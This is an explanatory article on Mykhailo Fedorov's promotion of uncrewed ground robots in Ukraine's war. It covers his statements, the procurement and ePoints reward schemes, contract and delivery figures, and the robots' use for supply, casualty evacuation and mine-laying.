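# Mykhailo Fedorov on ground robots in Ukraine's war

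## Who Fedorov is and what he has said about ground robots

Mykhailo Fedorov is a Ukrainian politician who headed the Ministry of Digital Transformation from 2019 and the Defence Ministry from January to July 2026. He became known during the war with Russia for building up Ukraine's supply of aerial drones. Since 2023 he has argued that Ukraine should do the same with ground robots, which are uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks that carry ammunition forward, bring wounded soldiers back, lay mines and, in some versions, shoot.

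Fedorov, born in 1991, came to government from advertising. *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile (Kramer, 2026), describes a teenager in Zaporizhzhia who liked video games, started a digital advertising business before finishing college and became a Facebook partner in selling targeted ads. Volodymyr Zelensky hired him to run social media advertising for the 2019 presidential campaign and then, when Fedorov was 28, put him in charge of moving government services online. He has never served in the military. According to Litnarovych, in *Ukraine’s Parliament Appoints Mykhailo Fedorov as New Defense Minister*, he was deputy prime minister and digital minister from 2019, took on innovation, education, science and technology in 2023, and became first deputy prime minister on 17 July 2025. Parliament made him defence minister on 14 January 2026, as Rzheutska reported in *Ukraine's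 new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform* (2026). He therefore did not run the defence ministry for most of the period in which he was promising robots to the army.

He did have the "Army of Drones", a state project to get aerial drones built and bought quickly. He said it "killed all bureaucracy" for manufacturers, raised their permitted profit margin to 25% and simplified the approval of new models. According to Frolova (2024), in *Robots Will Outnumber Soldiers on the Battlefield*, drone production had grown 120-fold by 2023, from several thousand to over a million. Fedorov has presented ground robots from the start as the next product to go through the same process.

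### What a ground robot is

Most ground robots at the front look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks, as Noone wrote in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The TerMIT, which Bloomberg described in *War in Ukraine Is Driving a Revolution in Military Technology* (2025), weighs 280 kilograms and is about as long as a shopping cart and twice as wide. One version has a bare steel platform for supplies, and another drops anti-tank mines. A person steers it over a wireless link. With an armed robot, the operator may sit in a dugout hundreds of metres away and aim the machine gun on a tablet, using day and thermal cameras. The link is vulnerable because radio is easy to jam. The satellite internet service Starlink holds a connection for much longer, but Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that it is "not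 impervious" either. Full autonomy would remove the need for a link, but even machines with the latest computer vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the armies. A ground robot keeps a soldier off the most dangerous stretch of road, but operators still have to steer it, plan the route, set up the communications and coordinate with other units.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 10 August 2023 Fedorov spoke at iForum, an IT conference in Kyiv. The organisers had him down for a talk on the achievements of the Army of Drones, in a panel that iForum's programme titled *Unmanned robotic systems as a war game changer* (2023). He used the occasion to announce a sequel. The task now, he said, was to carry the experience with drones into other fields and "launch an E-warfare Army and an Army of Robots", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine mulls “E-warfare Army”, “Army of Robots”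 following “Army of Drones” success*. ("E-warfare" is electronic warfare, chiefly jamming.)

He repeated the promise on 24 November 2023 at ForbesTech, another technology conference, and this time added "soon". Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine creating 'Army of Robots,' 'Army of Electronic Warfare'* (2023) reports that he was relying on "market opening, transparency" and on entrepreneurs who already know how to scale a product. He gave no number of robots, budget or date, and Euromaidan Press's *Minister* (2023) remarked on the lack of detail. At this point the state Army of Robots consisted of a name and a method borrowed from the drone project. Mukhina's *War’s next tech leap* (2026) covers a separate, private venture that Fedorov launched under the same name in September 2026, after he had left government.

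On 12 March 2024 Fedorov, still digital minister, announced on Telegram that mass production of ground robots was starting. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, had tried out more than 50 systems at a training ground, and some were already meant for combat. Rubryka's *Solutions to win* lists exploding "kamikaze" platforms, gun turrets, platforms for destroying positions and equipment, and machines for clearing mines, evacuating the wounded and moving ammunition. Court (2024), in *Minister*, adds mine-laying. Odessa Journal's *In Ukraine, over 50 new ground drones of various purposes were tested* lists "assault platforms" first instead of kamikaze platforms, which may only be a difference in translation.

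In the announcement, Fedorov said that the state was starting to buy robots "en masse", but the figure he gave was hundreds, to be paid for through the donation platform UNITED24. More than 140 systems were registered with Brave1 and 96 had passed a defence assessment, but only 14 had been through codification, the cataloguing step that clears equipment for military use. He expected the tested robots to reach the front "in a few months" and noted that a few, such as the ShaBlya machine-gun turret, were already there. He also said that ground robots would be "the next game changer of this war" and called them an "asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical superiority", two phrases he kept using afterwards.

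In August 2024 he was more careful, telling the French newspaper Le Monde that robotization alone would not defeat the Russian forces and that it had to be "integrated into the culture" of the army. (Frolova's report of that interview ran under a headline about robots outnumbering soldiers, but she doesn't quote him saying that.) That November, he wrote about four newly codified models that robots "replace soldiers so that they do not become live targets for enemy drones" (quoted in Militarnyi's *100 Ukrainian-Made Ground Drones Tested at Brave1 Training Ground*). This states his case better than the game-changer line because it explains why soldiers need replacing.

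Reuters interviewed him at the end of that month and published the result on 2 December 2024 as *Ukraine sees use of uncrewed ground vehicles, AI-targeting drones surging next year*. He said Ukraine had bought "several thousand ground platforms" in 2024, and for 2025, "I believe, we need tens of thousands". They would carry ammunition and supplies to infantry in the trenches and bring out the wounded. Fedorov was estimating a need rather than setting a target, and Reuters noted that he stopped overseeing drone procurement in the month of the interview.

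### 2025: robotic units and the Ratel H

Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, took the main organisational step of the following winter. On 5 February 2025 he announced that front-line brigades would get full robotic units, as Pohorilov reported in *Robotic units to be created in Ukrainian brigades, defence minister says* (2025). The decision was based on trials that the Defence Ministry and the armed forces had been running since the summer of 2024, and the General Staff worked out how to structure and man the units. *The Armed Forces of Ukraine are forming military units*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, quotes Umerov, his first deputy and a deputy commander-in-chief, but does not mention Fedorov. Fedorov's team developed, tested and promoted the machines in 2025, but he should not be credited with the units.

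In April he reported what he called the largest test of ground robots so far in Ukraine. Fifty teams sent more than 70 machines over an unfamiliar 10-kilometre course under jamming on constantly changing frequencies. Brave1 said such robots could lay mines remotely, fire on the enemy "and even hold positions". But according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms*, it also said it still had to work out a concept for a combat robot, so combat robots were further from ready than its first statement suggests.

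On 4 July 2025 Fedorov presented the Ratel H, a transporter that carries over 400 kilograms, tows up to 1.5 tonnes and can work at night. His statement, as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils ground robot that rescues wounded soldiers and hauls 1.5 tons* (2025), nearly repeats his March 2024 statement, including its references to an asymmetric response and game changers. The only difference is that he now said robots were "already becoming" a game changer, rather than that they "will be" one.

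A week later, in Rome, he discussed the longer-term future of aerial drones in an interview that RBC-Ukraine published as *Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city* (2025). He said that because Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone operators, Ukraine had to get its operators off the battlefield as well, first by letting them fly from any city in the country and later through full autonomy, which he thought was "probably a matter of years". The same reasoning applies to the person steering a ground robot from a dugout.

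By October, as first deputy prime minister, he was telling units that they could spend the points they earned for destroyed targets on ground robots, which "perform the most risky tasks on the battlefield". The tasks he named were moving ammunition and cargo and evacuating the wounded (Interfax-Ukraine, *Army of Ukraine to be able to exchange e-Points for robotic complexes*, 2025). The scheme was called Army of Drones.Bonus and had no separate Army of Robots brand.

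### As defence minister

At the Defence Ministry, Fedorov soon made stronger claims about ground robots. On 17 February 2026 he said that robots were now part of units' daily practice, and he set the goal of shifting front-line logistics to them as far as possible, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month* (2026). On 18 April he dropped that qualification in a Facebook post about a meeting with manufacturers and a plan to contract 25,000 robots in half a year: "Our goal — 100% of frontline logistics should be performed by robotic systems".

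Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) and Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026* (2026) both report the 100% goal but give no deadline for it. It is also unclear whether front-line logistics begins at the last few kilometres or further back. The post lists logistics and evacuation as separate tasks, so the 100% goal probably does not cover evacuating the wounded.

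Fedorov gave no percentage for fighting, but he told Kramer in the spring of 2026 that robotic systems would do all of it in the future. He predicted that no people would remain in the "kill zone", the miles-wide strip along the front where drones attack anything that moves. He wanted machines that could one day make lethal decisions on their own, and called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons".

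His time as minister ended before much of this could happen. On 15 July 2026 Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government, citing his conflict with the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi; slow reform of mobilisation also came up. Fedorov answered that Syrskyi and the General Staff had sabotaged that reform, distributed weapons unfairly and demanded his removal. He later added that lobbyists for arms contractors had worked against him. Nieczypor (2026), in *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, thinks his changes to procurement and his popularity mattered most. After protests, Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi too (Chatham House, *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy*, 2026). None of these accounts names ground robots as a cause. The robots were at most part of the background, a long quarrel over whether technology or infantry assault should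 come first.

Two weeks after losing his post, Fedorov gave the fullest version of his view to the New York Times. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), published on 31 July, he said he had no doubt that armies should leave combat to machines "wherever possible". He said war was heading for "the robotization of the front line", and then for autonomous systems that attack targets. Sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could, he said, replace most front-line infantry. Kramer notes that his position conflicts with that of the Red Cross and other groups, which want a human to judge who may lawfully be killed. Their objection applies much more to the autonomous weapons he forecasts than to a supply robot controlled by a soldier.

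Over two and a half years, Fedorov went from talking about reducing the number of people involved in logistics to talking about removing them. He also expanded his claims about combat. At first he included turrets and exploding platforms in a list of tested equipment, and later he presented robots as a substitute for most of the infantry, though he qualified this with "wherever possible". His reason did not change, and in June 2026 he was still writing that "the more tasks the robots perform, the more soldiers' lives we can save", in a post reported in Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*.

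### The argument behind the statements

Fedorov has never laid the case out as a formal argument, but it can be put together from what he has said:

1. Russia has more men to lose than Ukraine.
2. Drones make movement near the front deadly for anyone who attempts it.
3. Machines can do much of what soldiers now do there.
4. So machines should go first, and people only where machines cannot.

The first premise is hardly in dispute, since Russia's population is more than three times Ukraine's, as Court points out. To offset that imbalance, Fedorov as minister wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, which was more than Moscow could recruit, and to use robots to keep Ukraine's own losses down. The word "asymmetric" is more doubtful, because Russia also regularly uses ground robots, and any advantage Ukraine gets from them lasts only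 while it has more of them or better links to them.

Fedorov's second premise has independent support. Tollast, quoted in CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, called movement near the front "almost deadly" under observation from the air. Drones destroy ground robots too. Losing a machine is still better than losing a soldier, but the argument depends on machines being plentiful and cheap. Fedorov accepts this. At a weapons exhibition in March 2026, he kept asking about prices because, he said, a lot of the equipment would be shot down or blown up.

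The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Tollast says robots regularly save lives in resupply, casualty evacuation and mine clearance, and that they increasingly fight, but he expects them to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. He also told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block Starlink. If they find a cheap one, robots that work well today could lose contact with their operators.

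Some Ukrainian commanders go further and say that the idea of a rapid change to uncrewed battle has little to do with muddy trenches and broken bodies. Others, such as Kyrylo Veres of the K-2 brigade, welcomed a minister to whom "we don't have to explain anything". The disagreement became public in April 2026, after an assault unit called Skala lost four armoured vehicles and an unknown number of soldiers near Pokrovsk. Serhii Sternenko, an adviser to Fedorov, said treating people this way was a crime. Skala replied that its men had taken the risk to reach comrades who needed backup, and that Sternenko should enlist if he knew a better way to storm Pokrovsk.

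## How ground robots are funded, bought and given to units

Fedorov announced mass production of ground robots in March 2024. At the time, Tencore was delivering its first ten TerMITs; it is now Ukraine's largest producer of ground robots. Its director, Maksym Vasylchenko, described those months in dev.ua's *2025 is the year of the NRC* ("NRC" comes from the Ukrainian abbreviation for a ground robot). The team built the ten robots within a month, and the first customer was a charity, the Kolo Foundation. Nobody had given Tencore a specification. Makers built what they thought the army needed, partly from FPV drone components that did not suit a ground vehicle. Some units immediately understood how to use a TerMIT, while others lost theirs very quickly.

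### Grants, trials and approval

State help usually starts with Brave1. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told Military Times (2026) in February that its network included about 300 ground-robot companies, up from none in 2022, and that it had issued 175 grants to such developers, so at least 125 of the companies had received none. He did not say how large the grants were. Firms can also turn to investors and banks. Tencore raised $3.74 million from MITS Capital, which dev.ua calls a record public round for the sector. Under a government-supported lending scheme, any defence company may borrow up to UAH 500 million (about $11 million) over five years for investment, and up to UAH 100 million over three years for working capital, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over UAH 10 billion in concessional loans for the defence industry*.

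Brave1 also tests the robots and passes soldiers' comments to the developers, and the Defence Ministry then codifies the models it accepts. The total number of codified models was 14 in March 2024, and an undated page by the Ukrainian Ground Forces, *Unmanned and Robotic Systems*, puts it at around fifty. Approvals sped up sharply in 2026. The ministry approved fifty models between January and mid-June, according to *Міноборони допустило до експлуатації 50 наземних роботів з початку року* (2026) in the trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, and had reached 67 by 20 July, according to Delo.ua's *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі* (2026). One of these was the Bizon-L, a supply robot that carries 300 kilograms and has a range of 50 kilometres.

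Approval alone does not bring a maker orders. The best-known producers are Tencore, Ratel Robotics, Roboneers, DevDroid and Frontline Robotics, but Delo.ua's *Україна може вийти на виробництво десятків тисяч наземних роботів на рік* (2026) notes that there is no official ranking by deliveries or contract value. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many approved models the army buys in quantity.

### Contracts

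The Defence Procurement Agency either buys robots centrally for the army or signs framework agreements under which units order for themselves. Ukrainian Armor, which makes the Protector robot, signed such agreements at the end of 2025, and from 1 January 2026 units could order the Protector through Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence, the agency's digital supply system, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian Armor’s UB60D UAV and "Protector" UGV can be ordered via DOT-Chain*.

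As minister, Fedorov tried to make central buying faster and more predictable. In April 2026 he told manufacturers that the agency had begun signing contracts for 2027. He also announced a ground robot centre inside the ministry that would give manufacturers one office to deal with, as Ukrinform reported.

The agency changed how it buys ground robots on 25 August 2026, a month after Fedorov left. It would now hold tenders for supply and strike robots based on Defence Ministry specifications, and no maker could win more than half of any class. It had introduced the same rules for fibre-optic drones three days earlier. Mukhina (2026) reports in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* that ground robots had not been bought this way before. Makers now have the technical brief that Tencore lacked in 2024. The cap protects the army if one factory fails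 or is bombed, but it also means that if one robot is clearly better than its rivals, at least half the order must still go to worse ones.

### How ePoints work

Since late October 2025, units have also been able to get robots by spending points they earn. The scheme first awarded points for strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment. In 2025 the government extended it to robot supply runs, to record them and encourage all units to use robots, according to Mezha's *E-points will now be awarded for ground robot operations*. Zelensky announced that points for evacuating the wounded would start on 1 December.

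For a robot mission the procedure runs like this:

1. The unit plans the mission in DELTA, the army's digital command system, and reports the result there.
2. Specialists at Brave1 check the report.
3. DELTA calculates the points from a set tariff and credits them to the unit.
4. The unit chooses equipment on Brave1 Market and orders it directly from the manufacturer.
5. The state pays and organises delivery through DOT-Chain Defence.

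*DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the first and third steps but does not explain what counts as proof. *Роботизовані комплекси вперше виконали понад 30 000 місій за місяць* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) describes Brave1's role. That role is slightly awkward because Brave1 also funds and promotes the machines whose missions it verifies. Nobody has shown that it inflates the results.

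By June 2026 units could choose from more than 1,000 items, and goods in stock arrived in eight days on average, down from between 10 and 14 days, according to *Troops order the largest volume of UAVs, UGVs and EW systems* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Units can also buy components with points or pay for equipment with their own money.

Under the published tariff, a unit earns 70 to 120 points when a robot brings back one wounded soldier, depending on how complex the mission was. A unit gets 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. The simplest rescue therefore earns about as much as six enemy casualties, and the most complex as much as ten, or three destroyed tanks.

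Hrytseniuk gave Petrov no prices, so it is harder to say what 70 to 120 points will buy. The best clue is an official example from spring 2025, cited in The Armourer's Bench's *Brave1 Market*, in which 16,000 points would buy roughly 500 FPV drones, 500 drones for night work, 100 heavy drones and 40 reconnaissance aircraft. That is about 14 points per aircraft, so one rescue would buy five to eight of them. This is a crude average of cheap and expensive models, and the tariff has changed since then, when a Russian soldier was worth six points. There is no comparable example for the price of a ground robot.

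The tariff rewards saving a Ukrainian soldier far more than killing a Russian one, which fits Fedorov's stated purpose. It also rewards paperwork, which I don't think is bad, since the army wants to know which robots work.

 

Fedorov announced through Ukrinform that the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 between January and June 2026, so part of the growth in the official mission count must come from more units reporting, on top of any increase in driving. The ministry uses the results to help decide what to buy centrally. Manufacturers can see how their robots rank and which units use them most.

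The scheme's main weakness is that units with good equipment and skilled operators earn the most points and so get more equipment. Fedorov calls this a fair reward for results. But a badly supplied brigade may need robots more than a successful one does, and units in quiet sectors have fewer targets. Vitaliy Deynega, who founded the military charity Return Alive, doubts that points can measure how well a unit performs, according to dev.ua's *Zelensky announced that "e-points" will now be awarded for evacuating the wounded*. Soldiers also criticised Fedorov for calling the scheme "the magic of modern digital gamification". Awarding points per mission could tempt a unit to send two half-empty robots instead of one full one, though there is no public evidence of this. The ministry has not said how many points a supply run earns.

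The damage is limited because units also receive ordinary state supplies, so a brigade with few points still gets equipment, according to *Ukraine turned combat into currency* from Euromaidan Press. It is also limited because robots are a small part of the scheme. Units used points to order almost UAH 1.9 billion worth of robots in roughly the first half of 2026, according to *Machines instead of people* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, while orders for all equipment on Brave1 Market passed UAH 5 billion in June alone.

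Manufacturers complain that the state pays them late. Their association, the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, says the state owes individual companies between UAH 24 million and hundreds of millions for goods they supplied under ePoints. Parliament's national security committee has blamed a delay at the Defence Ministry.

### Targets, contracts and deliveries

Officials' figures for ground robots do not all count the same thing. *Ukrainian troops to receive 15,000 robots in 2025* (Volokita, 2025) gives the contract values for 2024 and early 2025. Kyiv Post reported Zelensky's target for 2026. Fedorov gave the total for the first half of 2026 on 9 July, as InternetUA reported in *16 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026).

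| Period | Claim or target | Who gave it | Contracts on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "several thousand" bought | Fedorov, to Reuters | Six contracts worth UAH 100 million in the second half of the year (Volokita) |
| 2025 | "tens of thousands" needed | Fedorov, to Reuters | 31 contracts worth UAH 6 billion in the first quarter (Volokita) |
| 2025 | 15,000 sent to the front | Hlib Kanievskyi, head of procurement policy at the Defence Ministry | About 11,000 to 12,500 robots over the year, by the calculation below |
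| First half of 2026 | 25,000 contracted | Fedorov | More than 22,000 by 9 July (InternetUA) |
| 2026 | at least 50,000 | Zelensky | More than 22,000 by July; no later total |

The UAH 100 million cannot have paid for Fedorov's "several thousand" robots, since 3,000 robots would have had to cost about $800 each. The state contracted more than 9,000 robots in the first quarter of 2025, according to dev.ua. At a total of UAH 6 billion, each cost at most UAH 670,000 (about $16,000). UAH 100 million would buy about 150 robots at that price.

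But the UAH 100 million leaves out other buyers, because it covers only Defence Ministry contracts from July 2024 on. Fedorov oversaw drone purchases at a different ministry until November, and he had also promised hundreds of robots through UNITED24. Vasylchenko says that charities, military units and private donors kept Tencore in business that year, while several other companies closed for lack of state contracts. But even Tencore delivered only "hundreds" of robots in 2024. A manufacturers' association cited by 112.ua said that private firms could have produced thousands but lacked orders. Fedorov's figure was probably too high, unless he was counting robots on order or robots that others had paid for.

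The figures for 2025 agree more closely. Fedorov described 25,000 as twice the 2025 total, which gives about 12,500. In July 2026 the ministry described 22,000 as nearly double, which gives a little over 11,000. Viktor Pavlov, a platoon commander who founded a school for robot operators, said in July 2025 that 10,000 were under contract, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine launches mass production of ground robotic systems* (2025). So the state signed for most of the year's robots in the first three months and added fairly few afterwards. The total was 2,500 to 4,000 short of Kanievskyi's target of 15,000 robots at the front. Because contracts come before deliveries, the real shortfall may have been larger.

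Fedorov came closer in 2026, missing his half-year target by up to 3,000 robots. In those six months the ministry contracted nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. To reach Zelensky's target of 50,000, it would have had to contract up to 28,000 more between July and December. At the 2025 price, the full 50,000 would cost about UAH 33 billion. Zelensky also said in the spring that contracts were already more than double the previous year's volume, which does not fit the ministry's "nearly double" in July unless he meant their value. In November, UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026) still gave the number contracted as 22,000.

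Much less is public about deliveries. On 9 July Fedorov said that some of the 22,000 were already reaching units. Eleven days later Delo.ua, citing the ministry, reported that units had received "thousands", of which 2,069 came through DOT-Chain Defence. All were Ukrainian-made and most were for supply, with fewer for engineering and combat. Neither Fedorov nor the ministry gave a delivery total, so the share of the 22,000 that brigades had by December 2026 is unknown.

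Factory capacity does not seem to be the main limit. Vasylchenko said in 2025 that defence companies were using about 40% of their capacity. In mid-July 2026 the industry council estimated that state contracts covered at most 25% of capacity across all kinds of weapons, according to LB.ua's *Defence Industry Council says weapons procurement contracts are insufficient* (2026). The council has an interest in larger orders, but its complaint matches Tencore's experience in 2024. Vasylchenko put the army's need at 40,000 robots a year and added that the army would also need to find operators, mechanics, workshops and transport for them.

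### The tax on robots

Ground robots for the army also became up to 20% more expensive in 2026, when a tax exemption ended (Kohanets, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms*). Until 1 January, Ukraine had exempted imported electric vehicles, a category that includes ground robots, from value-added tax. Makers had to revise their prices, which delayed contracts at the start of the year in which Fedorov wanted to double purchases.

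In April Fedorov said that he had unblocked contracting even where prices had changed, and that work on a full solution was under way. By then the agency had signed 19 contracts worth UAH 11 billion. His measure let purchases go ahead but did not remove the tax. Members of parliament drafted bill 15259, which would exempt supplies of ground robots from it. Ihor Fedirko, head of the industry council, said in May that he hoped Zelensky would sign the bill.

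Fedirko estimated that without the tax the army could get 20% more robots for the same budget, or several thousand on top of the planned 25,000. That arithmetic is right, because in the council's example a robot that costs UAH 1 million before tax costs the ministry UAH 1.2 million with it, so the price of five taxed robots buys six untaxed ones. But the council warned against expecting production costs to fall by 20%, since batteries, electronics and wages cost the maker the same either way. Most of the tax also returns to the state budget. The exemption would therefore mainly give the Defence Ministry more money for robots, which the government could also do by raising the ministry's budget.

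## Robots for supply, evacuation and mining

Most of the ground robots at the front carry cargo. Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of Tencore, said in July 2026 that only "a very small number" of its machines did combat work (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Tencore had delivered more than 4,000 robots by then. Fedorov's promise to get soldiers out of danger therefore depends mostly on how well robots deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, and less on how well they lay mines.

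### Supply

Earlier in the war, pickups or armoured vehicles took supplies most of the way to a position and soldiers carried them the rest. FPV drones have made driving nearly impossible close to the front, as Farrell (2026) explains in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Robot operators say the zone that Russian drones watch and mine is about 5 kilometres deep, and over 20 in the worst places, according to dev.ua's *NRCs provide almost all frontline logistics*. Without a robot, soldiers must walk that distance carrying perhaps 20 kilograms each.

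Indyukhova (2026) watched a night delivery near Kupiansk for *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*. Around midnight, soldiers hurriedly loaded drones, food and fuel onto several robots while Russian drones circled 5 kilometres away. A pilot 40 kilometres away steered the first robot, nicknamed Dream, and a crew at another command post flew a reconnaissance drone alongside it. The trip should have taken two hours. A Russian drone forced Dream to stop halfway, and about an hour later an attack set its cargo on fire. The other robots got through. The commander said "It's just a machine" and was not very upset, as he expected his mechanics to repair Dream.

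A single delivery still needs loaders, a driver, a drone crew, mechanics and someone at the position to unload. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that "if the ground robot is destroyed, its operator is not".

The TerMIT's load of about 200 kilograms, reported in The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026), is at the low end for supply robots. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said his unit's TerMIT made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip. Range differs between models. The Bizon-L can travel 50 kilometres, which is enough to cross even the deepest kill zone and return.

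Drones and mines stop most of the robots that fail to reach their destination. Rough ground stops others, and in cold weather a warm robot shows up brightly on a thermal camera. Hills and jamming can cut the radio link. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian officer described conditions in which robots failed to arrive four times out of five.

### Evacuation

Soldiers used to carry a wounded comrade to a vehicle, which might have to stop dozens of metres away, leaving them all exposed. Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, says evacuation by any kind of armoured vehicle has become practically impossible. In Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025), he says the biggest problem is the loss of the "golden hour", the period in which treatment is most likely to save someone.

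A robot evacuation typically takes about three hours, soldiers told Kyiv Post, so robots have not made evacuation within the golden hour possible again. A drone scouts the route first, and FPV drones often fly cover. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the military charity Dignitas, says evacuations also involve artillery support and distraction manoeuvres. Medics then have to take over at the end of the route. An evacuation therefore involves many people, though few of them are near the casualty.

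Losing the signal is more serious during an evacuation than on a supply run because it can strand a wounded person in the open. Units therefore use several links at once, such as Starlink, mobile networks and chains of wi-fi relays. They also talk to the passenger. The Insider describes a wounded man who took out a grenade and held it for part of the journey while the operators tried to calm him. On another robot, three wounded soldiers helped the operators by watching for drones and wiping mud and ice off the camera.

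In November 2025, the 1st Separate Medical Battalion used a ground robot to retrieve a soldier 33 days after he was wounded. Six earlier attempts had failed, with six robots lost. The seventh robot, which had an armoured capsule, hit a mine and drove another 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel, surviving a drone attack on the way. It covered 64 kilometres in all. A rescue that counts as one successful mission may therefore have taken seven attempts.

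Evacuations are a small share of robot missions. In the first two weeks in which the army recorded these missions in DELTA, in December 2025, it verified 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations (1.4% of the total), according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). Fedorov said in February that evacuation by robot had been "an isolated occurrence" six months earlier, Ukrainska Pravda reported. In the summer of 2025, however, Shipovich was already calling the return of the wounded and dead one of the robots' main functions, so Fedorov may have exaggerated the change somewhat.

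Armoured ambulances are still needed alongside robots. Humeniuk says uncrewed systems carry the wounded one to three kilometres, which leaves a long way to a hospital. A company that makes both robots and armoured vehicles says the two complement each other (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). Ukraine has an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation.

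### Mining

Engineers traditionally carry anti-tank mines forward and place them by hand. A robot can carry the mines to the spot and drop them there. Engineers still have to load it, choose the place and record where the mines are, so that their own side does not drive over them. The same drones, mud and jamming hinder the robot, which may also hit Russian mines.

There is much less evidence for robots laying mines than for robots carrying supplies. The best-known figure comes from Vasylchenko of Tencore, who said that one TerMIT laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian drones destroyed it. A common anti-tank mine, the TM-62, weighs about 10 kilograms, so a TerMIT can carry about 20 and would have needed some 75 trips. That would be an extraordinarily long life for a robot near the front. The claim may well be true, but it is a manufacturer's account of its best machine and doesn't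 show what a typical one does.

RAND says Ukraine has used robots extensively for laying and clearing mines. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* lists only supply and evacuation as large-scale roles, and mining as one of the tasks robots "are also intended to perform". Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an army officer responsible for developing ground systems, gave the only breakdown of missions. He said 47% were supply or evacuation and around 25% were engineering, which includes mining.

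Rovenskyi's 47% dates from the summer of 2025 and is hard to apply to 2026. If his shares had held in October 2026, that month's 31,398 supply and evacuation missions would imply about 16,700 engineering missions. No official has reported close to that many. Supply has probably grown much faster than mining since he spoke, partly because units earn ePoints for it.

### The official mission count

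The Defence Ministry's monthly totals cover supply and evacuation. The latest series appears in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The running totals below are sums of the monthly figures.

| 2026 | Missions | Total since January |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 | 15,471 |
| March | 9,072 | 24,543 |
| April | 11,028 | 35,571 |
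| May | 14,059 | 49,630 |
| June | 16,663 | 66,293 |
| July | 19,935 | 86,228 |
| August | 25,136 | 111,364 |
| September | 28,491 | 139,855 |
| October | 31,398 | 171,253 |

Most of Fedorov's claims match the table. On 17 February he reported over 7,000 missions for January, according to ArmyInform's *In January, Ground Robotic Systems Completed Over 7,000 Combat and Logistics Tasks* (2026). His figure of more than 50,000 by early June is also consistent with the table, since the total was 49,630 at the end of May and units were completing over 500 missions a day.

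In April, Fedorov said ground robots had carried out over 9,000 missions in March and about 21,500 in the first quarter, as reported in Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Will Procure 25,000 UGVs* (2026). The March figure is right, but the totals for the three months add up to 24,543. His own ministry had published about 24,500, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026) on the news site Censor.NET. Fedorov did not explain the error, which made his record look worse.

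The ministry has also slightly revised its figures for recent months. It first reported 19,969 missions for July, then 19,940 in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), and finally 19,935. Missions are apparently still being removed after the month ends, which is mildly reassuring about the checks.

Growth continued after Fedorov left office in July. August was the first month above 25,000, and October's total was more than four times January's. Fedorov deserves some credit for those months too because he had set up much of the buying and the reward scheme, although his successor, Yevhenii Khmara, kept the programme going.

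The growth in missions between January and May came from more units reporting them. The number of reporting units rose from 67 in November 2025 to 117 in January and 230 by early June, while the average went from about 64 missions per unit in January to 61 in May. Some of the new units had just received robots. Others may have been using them for months without recording the trips in DELTA. The ministry has not published comparable unit figures for the autumn, when the total number of missions was twice as high as in May.

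The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has had a battalion for ground robots since November 2025, according to ArmyInform's *Ground robots in War* (2025). A year later, Farrell found robot companies or battalions in almost every Ukrainian brigade.

The table counts only successful missions and leaves out robots that burned on the way, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it. It also omits cargo weight, but this can be estimated. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives a normal load as 200 to 300 kilograms, and a Khartiia Brigade battalion that moved over 25 tons in about 80 missions averaged slightly more. At 200 to 300 kilograms each, October's missions would have delivered at most 6,300 to 9,400 tonnes, since an unknown share of them were evacuations.

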